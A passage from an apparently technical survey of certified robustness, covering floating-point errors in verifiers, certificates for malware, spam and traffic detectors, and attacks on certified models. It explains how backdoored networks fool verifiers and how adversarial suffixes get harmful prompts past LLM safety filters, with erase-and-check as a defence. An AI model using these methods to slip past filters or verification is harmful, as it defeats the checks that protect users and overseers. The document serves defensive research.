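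A theorem could in principle show that the gap is permanent, but it would have to establish that every network accurate and robust enough to match the leaderboard has no robustness proof short enough to find. The existing impossibility results cover only interval bounds and single-neuron relaxations, and a verifier can get past both limits by splitting the problem into cases.

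## Can a certificate be wrong?

A certificate can be false even if the theorem behind it is correct. The certificate is a proof about a mathematical function on real numbers, but the deployed classifier is a program that only approximates that function, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. Verifiers are programs too, so they also round, and they can contain bugs.

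### How rounding changes a decision

Neural networks often run in single precision, a format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number. It can store 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly but not 16,777,217, which rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose a margin is the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

The true value is 0.5, so the decision is correct. A computer that adds from left to right loses the 1 in the first step, gets −0.5 and picks the wrong class, while one that cancels the two large numbers first gets 0.5. Double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, gives 0.5 in either order.

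The network's designer usually doesn't control the order. According to Szász and colleagues, it depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware it can vary from run to run.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers. If the scores are around 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about a millionth apart, so rounding normally matters only for inputs very close to the decision boundary. Tree ensembles are less exposed to rounding errors than networks. If the verifier and the deployed program use the same number format, comparing a stored feature with a stored threshold involves no rounding, so errors can arise only when the leaf values are added.

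### Attacks on inputs near the boundary

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding error because they certify inputs right up to the boundary, with no margin for it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on the mixed-integer encoding. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then looked for an image within the permitted distance that the real program classified differently. They found such pairs for five ways of running a network's convolutions in the PyTorch library, each of which rounds differently and needed its own search. They also produced wrong results from CROWN, an incomplete verifier, but only by choosing the network's design or weights as well as its inputs.

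Rounding in the certifier's arithmetic can also make a certified radius too large. A linear classifier with weights (1, 2, 2) has a weight vector of length 3, so an input with a margin of 1 has an ℓ2 radius of exactly 1/3. In single precision, 1/3 becomes about 0.33333334, and a change of that length can just cross the decision boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed in 2024 that rounding inflates certified radii in this way, and they found adversarial examples within the inflated radii (recounted in Murray, 2026, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*). The radius of a smoothed classifier is also computed in floating point, so it can be too large for the same reason.

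### Networks that behave differently on different machines

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger, and a complete verifier still certified them as robust. Their attack exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it worked on three verifiers that use such solvers but on none that rely on bound propagation.

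Szász and colleagues then built backdoors triggered by the computing environment rather than the input. They started from an MNIST network trained to be robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and added neurons whose output depends on the precision or the order of additions. The altered network is 98.11% accurate in some environments and 0.11% accurate in others. On a graphics processor, one such network misclassified almost every image when it received them one at a time, but worked normally on batches of ten.

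Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on 100 images. None detected the backdoor that depends on precision. Of the three backdoors that depend on order, all eight verifiers detected the easiest, four detected a harder one, and none detected the hardest. The hardest one never activated in any environment they tried, so its false certificates show a possible danger rather than an observed failure.

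Several of these verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the result of exact arithmetic, and the deployed program may return a different value. For example, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision involves no rounding, so a verifier that uses this order gets exactly 2. A machine that starts with 2²⁴, adds the 1s one at a time and then subtracts 2²⁴ loses both 1s to rounding and gets 0.

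Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard, but a verifier doesn't need the exact worst case. Each addition has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, and the absolute values in this sum add up to about 2²⁵, so three additions together can be wrong by at most about 6 in any order. The resulting range, from −4 to 8, includes the 0 that the verifier missed.

### Correcting a Lipschitz certificate

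Lipschitz certificates rely on a constant that usually overstates how sensitive the network is. Murray tested whether this slack protects the certificates from rounding errors, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also computes exactly.

For ordinary networks, the slack was enough in practice. Murray used ℓ2 radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10, and found no counterexample to any test image's certificate. Counterexamples turned up only around specially constructed inputs, at radii of about two millionths or less.

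The slack did not prevent false certificates when the attacker chose the weights. Murray altered the networks so that large internal values cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in practice. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On the altered Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at least 204 and 370 were false, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates issued.

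A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed program is not a Lipschitz function. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant and subtracts the rounding errors separately. If L bounds how fast the margin can change, the new check is

m̂(x) − Lε − E₀ − E_ε > 0,

where m̂(x) is the margin that the program computes, E₀ bounds its rounding error at x, and E_ε bounds the error anywhere within distance ε. The exact margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E₀. At any permitted neighbour, the exact margin is lower by at most Lε, and the computed one by at most another E_ε. For example, with a computed margin of 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the certificate holds if the two errors add up to less than 0.2.

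The certifier calculates the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds a new error, which grows with the number of terms in each sum and the size of the values. The certifier also has to check that no value becomes too large for the format to store.

The table shows how much this correction lowers certified accuracy in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 28 features.

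| Model | ℓ2 radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | With error bounds | With tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while Lε, the margin required by the ordinary check, grows only with the radius. In double precision the correction doesn't reduce the number of certified images, but in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the method certifies none. It also correctly rejects every image on the altered networks at the standard radii. The guarantee assumes standard rounding rules and doesn't yet cover specialised accelerators or operations that combine several steps.

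### Bugs, and tests with known answers

Bugs can produce false certificates far from any decision boundary, and these errors are hard to notice. A counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier usually gives no evidence when it answers "robust", so others can refute that answer only by finding a counterexample themselves.

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou received credit for proving every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark on which no tool had found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these proofs were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's perfect score on the vision transformers in 2026 resembles Marabou's result, which is another reason to doubt it.

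SoundnessBench tests for such errors with networks whose counterexamples the designers know in advance. For half the inputs, they choose a random point in the perturbation set and train the network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to make the network robust elsewhere and hide the point from attacks. They discard any input for which a stronger attack still finds a counterexample. The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that "not robust" is always the right answer. The benchmark contains 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

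The competition uses its own versions of the benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid errors by never answering "robust". The 2026 version has 60 instances, and five tools proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 39 and PyRAT found seven.

The networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark encode logic formulas, and the right answers are all known in advance. The benchmark can therefore show when a verification tool gives a wrong answer. But all its networks have a single hidden layer, so it would not reveal a bug in how a tool handles convolutions or attention.

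### What the competition can detect

Because a wrong answer loses 150 points, 15 times what a correct one earns, a tool gains from guessing only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. Ladner and colleagues give the number of penalised answers in the 2026 regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
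| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| CORA | 1 |
| Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 0 |

These totals combine false proofs with "not robust" answers that lacked a valid counterexample, so they don't measure unsoundness directly. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. This fits the results on the text benchmark, where Agate had 661 penalties and the best tools found 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the same benchmark, and without them it would have placed third overall. α,β-CROWN's only error was on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed.

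A tool with no penalties may still be unsound, because the organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and answers "robust" if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes this method as high-confidence but unsound, yet SobolBox received credit for nine proofs on the image-generator benchmark, one more than any other tool.

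In 2026, the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, one tool could prove robustness within a radius while another submitted a change slightly larger than that radius. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers compute the network's output themselves, using the same fixed software version for every tool.

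If that output violates the property, the counterexample earns points and shows that any tool that returned "robust" was wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but doesn't count against those tools. Contradictory results can therefore both score in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so every validity check of this kind depends on the software that runs it.

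### Remedies and their costs

The standard protection against rounding in a verifier is outward rounding, which always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. DeepPoly and DeepZ, two methods in the verification tool ERAN, do this and also add terms for the network's own rounding. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN (the competition winner), Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, so they offer no formal protection against rounding.

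Accounting for rounding can make bounds much looser. Murray tested a version of DeepPoly that runs on graphics processors, using smaller perturbation sets than for the Lipschitz certificates. On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly's certified accuracy was 41.3% when single-precision rounding errors were ignored and 3.0% when they were included, even though the test understated them. On MNIST, including them lowered certified accuracy only from 97.1% to 96.7%. Murray's Lipschitz certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, while DeepPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

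Another option is to deploy a network that computes entirely in whole numbers, as some compressed networks do, so that the order of additions no longer matters. The verifier then has to analyse that network instead of the original. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is also sound for a floating-point network if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier copies its order, precision and rounding exactly. Such a certificate may not hold on a different machine.

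Proof production protects against bugs in the verifier. The verifier writes a proof that each case contains no counterexample, and a much simpler program checks that proof. For the two-neuron network from earlier sections, the proof would list three cases: h₁ inactive, h₂ inactive, and both active. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic in each is right. It can use exact fractions, and its result doesn't depend on the search or the solver being correct. However, a search that ends with a million cases needs a proof with a million entries.

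Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022, and the NeuralSAT team has since published a method for generating and checking proofs. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier proof production methods work only with the verifier they were built for. The competition doesn't require proofs of robustness yet, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof usually applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out rounding errors in deployment.

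A certifier can also be formally verified, which removes the need to check each answer. This is practical for Lipschitz certificates because the check is a short calculation. Tobler and colleagues' certifier uses exact fractions, which make its preparation so slow that bounding the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours. Murray does the main calculation in double precision, tracks the rounding error, and bounds all the layers in about 20 seconds. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theory, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that issue the certificates. Nobody has yet built a certifier that accounts for rounding in the network and has fully verified code.

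## What has been certified for malware, spam and text filters?

Even a sound certificate for a malware detector, spam filter or text filter is only useful if it covers the right changes, so its value depends mostly on how well its perturbation set matches the edits attackers make. A photograph is still a photograph after every pixel is altered slightly, but a program usually won't run after the same is done to its bytes. An attacker needs a file or message that still works after editing, and can often get one with edits that are huge by the usual distance measures.

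### Feature vectors and working programs

Most malware detectors turn a program into a list of features before classifying it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs themselves. An attacker may find a list of features that the detector accepts, but no program may have those features. Even if one does, the attack also requires that it do what the original did, look plausible to an analyst and survive preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs. Editing a program also has side effects on its features. When Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Android malware detectors by transplanting code from harmless apps, the transplants brought in features beyond the ones the researchers wanted.

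An ℓp ball around a program's feature vector includes many vectors that no program can have. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified small networks trained on BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs with 2,381 features each. One feature is the file's entropy, which measures how evenly its byte values are spread, and others count how often each byte value occurs. The counts determine the entropy, so it can't change while they all stay the same. Another feature is 1 if the file has a debug section and 0 if not. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around a file with a debug section includes the value 0.9 for this feature, which no file can have.

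The ball also leaves out changes that are easy to make. Suppose a program is 100,000 bytes long and has an entropy of 7 bits per byte. Appending a million zero bytes usually doesn't affect how it runs, but it makes the file 11 times as long and lowers the entropy to about 1. No small ball contains that change. Including impossible changes in the ball only makes a certificate harder to get, but leaving out easy ones means that malware with a certificate can still evade detection.

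Robinette and colleagues set the permitted changes separately for each type of feature, because some raw values are only 0 or 1 while others reach several billion. VeriVITAL's *Malware Detection*, a tutorial on the same data, lets the attacker change the continuous features, the discrete features, both types, or every feature. Separating features by type avoids some meaningless changes, but the verifier still treats the features within a group as independent.

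Robinette and colleagues also verified networks that classify malware from images, in which each byte of the program becomes a grey pixel. They used radii such as 2/255. Changes of that size are harmless in a photograph but not in machine code. On Intel processors, for example, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal", so raising one pixel by a single step can reverse the condition for a jump.

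### PDF files

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bases the perturbation set on the document's structure. A PDF file is a tree of objects, with separate branches for things like pages and metadata. The distance is the number of branches directly below the root that the attacker changes, however much changes inside each one. Inserting a thousand pages from a harmless document into the page branch therefore counts as one change, even if it alters hundreds of features.

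They trained a neural network on bounds over these sets, much as in certified training for images. Its certified accuracy averaged 92.27% over three properties that limited insertions and deletions. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.74%, but the network flagged 0.56% of harmless files, whereas ordinary PDF classifiers can keep this rate below 0.1%. A mail server scanning a million harmless PDFs would raise 5,600 false alarms at the network's rate, compared with fewer than 1,000 at the lower rate.

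The training also helped against attackers who ignored the stated limits. They needed up to 21 times as many basic edits to evade this network as to evade the networks it was compared with.

A detector can also be immune to insertions by design. If insertions can only increase the feature values, and the malware score never falls when a feature rises, then adding content can't make a detected malicious file look harmless. Incer and colleagues proposed such a monotonic malware detector in 2018, but a model of this kind can't use the presence of anything as evidence that a file is safe. *Certifiably Robust Malware Detectors by Design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) also builds robustness into the model's structure, and reports a limited loss of detection performance.

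### Raw bytes

Some malware detectors, such as the neural network MalConv, read a program's bytes directly. Attackers can insert, delete or replace bytes, so the natural way to measure their changes is edit distance, the smallest number of such edits that turns one file into another. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness under edit distance with a form of randomized smoothing that deletes bytes at random instead of adding noise. The smoothed detector classifies many shortened copies of the file and takes the majority vote.

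The radius follows from a short argument. Suppose each byte is deleted with probability p and an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, all the replaced bytes disappear, and the detector sees exactly what it could have seen from the original file. The attack can therefore lower the share of votes for "malware" by at most 1 − pʳ. If that share was q, the decision is safe as long as

q − (1 − pʳ) > ½.

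Insertions and deletions do no more damage than replacements, so the same condition covers every kind of edit. Even a unanimous vote allows only a limited number of edits:

| Share of bytes deleted | Average bytes left from a 1 MB file | Largest certifiable edit |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 30,000 | 22 bytes |
| 99.5% | 5,000 | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 692 bytes |
| 99.99% | 100 | 6,931 bytes |

With MalConv as the base model, Huang and colleagues certified 91% of files at a radius of 128 bytes, even though the detector sees only about one byte in 200. But 128 bytes is only about 0.01% of a one-megabyte file, and an attacker can easily append 10,000 bytes. To certify against that, the detector would have to classify the file from about 69 of its million bytes.

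*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers much longer edits, but only if they are in one continuous run. The method divides the file into windows, classifies each window separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are 20 windows of 100,000 bytes. A run of up to 100,000 altered bytes overlaps at most two windows, so it can change at most two votes. If at least 13 windows vote "malware", at least 11 will still do so after the attack, and the decision stays the same. The certificate is deterministic, and Saha and colleagues report only a marginal loss of accuracy.

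DRSM's guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes one byte in each of the 20 windows, though a deletion-based certificate could. Inserting a byte near the start of the file is also a problem for fixed windows, because it shifts everything after it. A window certificate therefore suits attacks that append or overwrite a block, while a deletion certificate suits a few scattered edits. Neither covers an attacker who rewrites or compresses the whole program.

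### MalBeWare

The verification competition includes a malware benchmark called MalBeWare, which Kaulen and colleagues already list for 2025. In 2026 it had three networks, each with about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters, and 50 properties per network. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 150 instances, proving 121 and finding counterexamples for 29. It therefore certified 81% of the instances, though they may not be a random sample of programs.

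Eight of the twelve tools listed for the benchmark settled more than 90% of it, including SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases. Computation is therefore not the main obstacle for networks of this size. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark when they published their results. Without knowing which changes the properties permit, nobody can tell how much protection the 81% represents against a malware author's real edits. The competition results also don't include the networks' accuracy, so the effect on accuracy of making them verifiable is unknown.

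Another malware benchmark appeared in 2026. GREIA's *2026 IJCI* provides a detector and a set of properties in the file formats that the competition uses.

### Network traffic

Intrusion detectors look for attacks in network traffic. Their features are in different units, such as bytes, seconds and numbers of packets, so a single radius for all of them makes little sense. *BARS* (Wang et al., 2023) uses randomized smoothing with noise adapted to the features and the decision boundary. In tests on three traffic-analysis systems, it certified larger regions than earlier smoothing methods.

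A simple case shows why separate noise levels help. If feature i gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the smoothing theorem covers every change δ for which

√(Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(pA).

With pA = 0.9, the limit is 1.28. If the noise is 2 seconds for a connection's duration and 50 bytes for its average packet size, the guarantee covers changes of up to 2.56 seconds in duration alone or 64 bytes in packet size alone. If both features had the same noise value, one of these ranges would be far too large or far too small.

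These are still changes to features, but delaying one packet can alter several averages at once, and inserting dummy packets changes the length of the sequence, which additive noise doesn't cover. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore smooths the traffic itself. It covers attacks that combine lengthening packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones, all of which an attacker can do without breaking the connection.

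### What each change costs a spammer

Spam detectors often use tree ensembles, with features such as an account's age and how often it posts. A spammer can change the number of daily tweets for free, but can get an older account only by waiting or buying one. The direction of a change also matters, because sending fewer messages defeats the purpose of spam. Yizheng Chen and colleagues build these costs into training in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021). Their method made a Twitter spam detector 10.6 times as costly to evade as the baseline.

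The same group also proposed security properties that limit the effect of cheap changes on the score. Calzavara and colleagues verified three of them for large-spread ensembles, whose structure makes verification fast. The properties concern the raw score, which is the sum of the trees' outputs. A logistic function turns this score into a probability, so 0 means a 50% probability of spam and 3.89 means 98%.

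- Stability: setting one cheap feature to any value moves the raw score by at most 8.
- Maximum score decrease: changing cheap features lowers the raw score by at most 3.89.
- Small neighbourhood: if no feature moves by more than ε standard deviations, the raw score moves by at most c × ε. The limit is 5 for spam accounts (ε = 0.1) and 15 for spam web addresses (ε = 1.5).

To check these properties, the verifier finds the largest rise or fall in the score that the permitted changes can cause. For the two properties about cheap features, it rules out every leaf that requires a change to any other feature. For stability, training lets only one tree use the feature being tested. For maximum score decrease, training lets only one tree use each cheap feature.

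Eight of the 15 account features and four of the 25 web address features are cheap for an attacker to change. Calzavara and colleagues trained a separate model for each property and dataset. The changes in brackets are relative to the best ordinary boosted model. F1 combines the share of spam caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Dataset | Property | Accuracy | F1 | Inputs verified | Total time |
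|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Stability | 95% (0) | 95% (−1) | 100% | 3 s |
| Accounts | Maximum score decrease | 94% (−1) | 94% (−2) | 100% | 1 s |
| Accounts | Small neighbourhood | 93% (−2) | 93% (−3) | 100% | 1 s |
| Web addresses | Stability | 97% (−2) | 97% (−2) | 100% | 12 s |
| Web addresses | Maximum score decrease | 99% (0) | 98% (−1) | 100% | 8 s |
| Web addresses | Small neighbourhood | 99% (0) | 98% (−1) | 100% | 4 s |

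The test sets contain 4,000 accounts and 63,401 web addresses, so every check took less than a millisecond per input on average.

Spammers may still be able to change the decisions of a model with perfect scores. A model can satisfy stability and still let one feature move the raw score from 4 to −4, which lowers the probability of spam from 98% to 2%. The small-neighbourhood limit for web addresses is even looser. Maximum score decrease has the clearest practical meaning. If the model gives an input at least a 98% probability of being spam, the permitted change can't bring that probability below 50%.

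The tests were also narrower than the definitions. Calzavara and colleagues checked stability for only one feature per dataset, the number of daily tweets for accounts and the tweet count for web addresses. For maximum score decrease, they let the attacker change only one low-cost feature at a time. No existing tool could check these properties directly on ordinary boosted models, so no comparison shows how often those models already satisfy them.

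### From known spam to all spam

All these proofs are local, so they cover only the accounts and addresses in the test set. Spammers keep creating new ones that may look quite different, and a global version of each property would cover those too.

Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with such guarantees in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021). Each classifier is an ensemble of logical rules. A verifier searches all possible inputs for a violation, training adjusts the classifier to remove it, and the process repeats until the verifier finds none. One classifier for Twitter accounts satisfied five global properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than those of an ordinary boosted model, which satisfied none of the five.

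Calzavara and colleagues leave global verification to future work, but their models allow a simple check for stability. Only one tree uses the feature, so changing it can move the score by at most the difference between that tree's highest and lowest leaf values. If this difference is at most 8, stability holds for every input. A stable model may still fail the check, because moving between some pairs of leaves may require changing other features too.

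### Filters for harmful prompts

Language-model services often use a filter to block harmful requests. An attacker can try to get a request through by adding tokens, such as a string of apparent nonsense at the end. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter against this with a method called erase-and-check. The method removes tokens from the prompt in every permitted way, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

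If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The full procedure therefore blocks the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. The proof doesn't require noise or any assumption about how the filter works. The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests.

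The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may be additions:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 10²⁰ |

The first case is practical, the second takes a lot of computation, and the third is impossible unless the attacker can add only a few tokens. With up to three scattered tokens, there are still 166,751 versions.

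Checking more versions also causes more false alarms. Removing the last word from "How do I shoot a dog portrait" leaves a request that a filter might well flag. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions would block 19% of safe prompts. In practice the errors overlap because the versions are similar. Using the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues certified more than 90% of harmful prompts against endings of up to 20 tokens, while letting through more than 90% of safe prompts. A small classifier trained for the task was faster and more accurate. They also tested a variant that checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts, which saves time but loses the guarantee.

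The certificate covers added tokens and nothing else. An attacker who rephrases the request, translates it or adds 21 tokens is outside it.

### Boxes around sentences

Covering paraphrases requires a different perturbation set. The safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A small network then classifies the embedding. One of the benchmark's two datasets contains questions asking whether a chatbot is human, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The other contains medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could cause harm.

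According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's developers built the sets by generating variants of each relevant sentence. They changed characters and words and had the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence. They then took the smallest box containing the variants' embeddings. The box has 30 dimensions, and its side lengths can differ, so it fits the variants more closely than an ℓ∞ ball would. A verifier must prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the correct class.

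The benchmark has 1,080 boxes, each with a 20-second limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in the other 662. Only 39% of the boxes can therefore be certified, even though the developers had trained the networks on attacks within such boxes.

A proof for a box need not cover every paraphrase, because the box is built from the variants that the developers generated, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it in any of the 30 dimensions. Suppose the variants were a random sample of all paraphrases and the dimensions were independent. With m variants, a new paraphrase would fall within the box's range in any one dimension with probability (m − 1)/(m + 1), and in all 30 with probability ((m − 1)/(m + 1))³⁰. This is about 5% for 20 variants, 55% for 100 and 94% for 1,000. Real embeddings are not this simple, and an attacker would choose unusual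 paraphrases.

The box also contains points that are not the embedding of any sentence. If two variants have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box around them includes (0, 1), which may match no text or text with another meaning. Some of the 662 counterexamples may therefore be points that no attacker could reach by typing a sentence. Checking this would require a search for sentences whose embeddings lie close to the counterexamples.

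Defining the set by words avoids this problem. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace each word with any word from a fixed list of similar ones, and uses interval bounds to cover all the combinations. If ten words in a sentence have five alternatives each, one proof covers about 60 million texts that an attacker could actually send. The proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that changes the word order or uses a word outside the list.

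## What can an attacker still do to a certified model?

Even if a certificate is sound and covers a realistic set of changes, an attacker can make a change outside that set, tamper with the training data, or make the certificate fail so that the system has to operate without the model. None of these attacks contradicts the proof. Researchers disagree about how much they matter, partly because they mean different things by "security".

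### A certificate for an attacked input

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class. Researchers usually present it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but that assumes the input is unaltered and the model's answer is right, and neither is known in deployment. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the model labels it "dog", the nearest input with a different label may be one labelled "cat".

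According to their first theorem, a certificate can be for the right class or a wrong one, so it doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. Their example is the earlier constant classifier, with a class probability of 0.75. At σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing gives every input a certified radius of 0.34. On a test set with ten equally common classes, 90% of those certificates are for the wrong class.

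The example proves that wrong answers can have certificates, but a useful model's certificates still carry information if there is a limit on how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose the model assigns class A to the original input with certified radius R, and a different class B to the altered input with certified radius r. The two certified neighbourhoods can't overlap, because the model would have to assign two classes to any point in both. The attacker must therefore have moved the input by at least R + r. If the attacker can move inputs by at most ε, a certificate of radius ε on the received input proves that the model assigns the same class to the original.

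Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against such an attacker, but still conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. That absence is weak evidence of an attack, however. On Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, 17.5% of unaltered test images are correctly classified but have no certificate.

An attacker can make changes that are small under a different distance from the one certified. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r also covers every ℓ1 change of size up to r, and an ℓ∞ certificate of radius r covers all ℓ2 changes only up to size r. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, for example, the certificate no longer covers an image if one colour value changes by nine brightness steps out of 255.

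### Using certificates to search

Certificates can also guide an attack. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that computes the certified radius at every step. The class can't change within that radius, so the attack steps just beyond it, in the direction that most reduces the top class's lead. Once it reaches a wrong class, it can move back towards the original input by almost the certified radius at that point without leaving the wrong class. For example, if the boundary is 1 away and the certificates are exact, a step 10% longer than the radius ends 1.1 from the original, where the new radius is 0.1. Moving back by 90% of that gives a successful change of size 1.01.

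According to the abstract, this attack produces norm-minimising adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces the median change by more than 10%. The 74% probably refers to how often each attack found the smallest change. It can't refer to success rates, because PGD succeeded more often in every test. The figure isn't in the results table, where the guided attack's share of smallest changes ranges from 63% to 97%. The other attacks were PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and, except on ImageNet, AutoAttack. All of them had full access to the smoothed models.

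PGD was the closest competitor:

| Dataset | σ | Guided: success | Guided: median ℓ2 change | PGD: success | PGD: median ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 2.02 | 91% | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 2.23 | 99% | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 0.83 | 92% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 1.26 | 99% | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 1.14 | 82% | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 1.43 | 91% | 3.42 |

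Each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the success rates are close, so the reductions of 7% to 15% are credible. On ImageNet, the guided attack failed on many more images than PGD. If those images were harder to attack, its median would be lower even if it never found a smaller change than PGD did on the same image. The gain in speed is clearer, since the guided attack took between 9% and 60% of PGD's time.

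The attack doesn't break any certificates. On CIFAR-10, its median change was 0.83, which is 56% larger than the certified radius. The experiment also doesn't show that certified models are easier to fool than ordinary ones, because it included only attacks on certified models. The margin of Brau and colleagues' ordinary network fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 around one image, which is much smaller than the median change of 0.83.

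Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret, along with the class probabilities that an attacker could use to calculate them. This makes sense for a service that customers can only query, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can compute the certificates anyway.

### Certificates for the wrong class

An attacker can also try to get a wrong prediction certified. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack. Against a smoothed classifier, it searches for a change that makes the model choose the same wrong class on hundreds of noisy copies of the image. The attack penalises rough textures, large shifts in average colour, and differences between the red, green and blue changes, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. The change often looks like soft shading.

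The table gives the average certified radius of unaltered images and of attacked images in the wrong class.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
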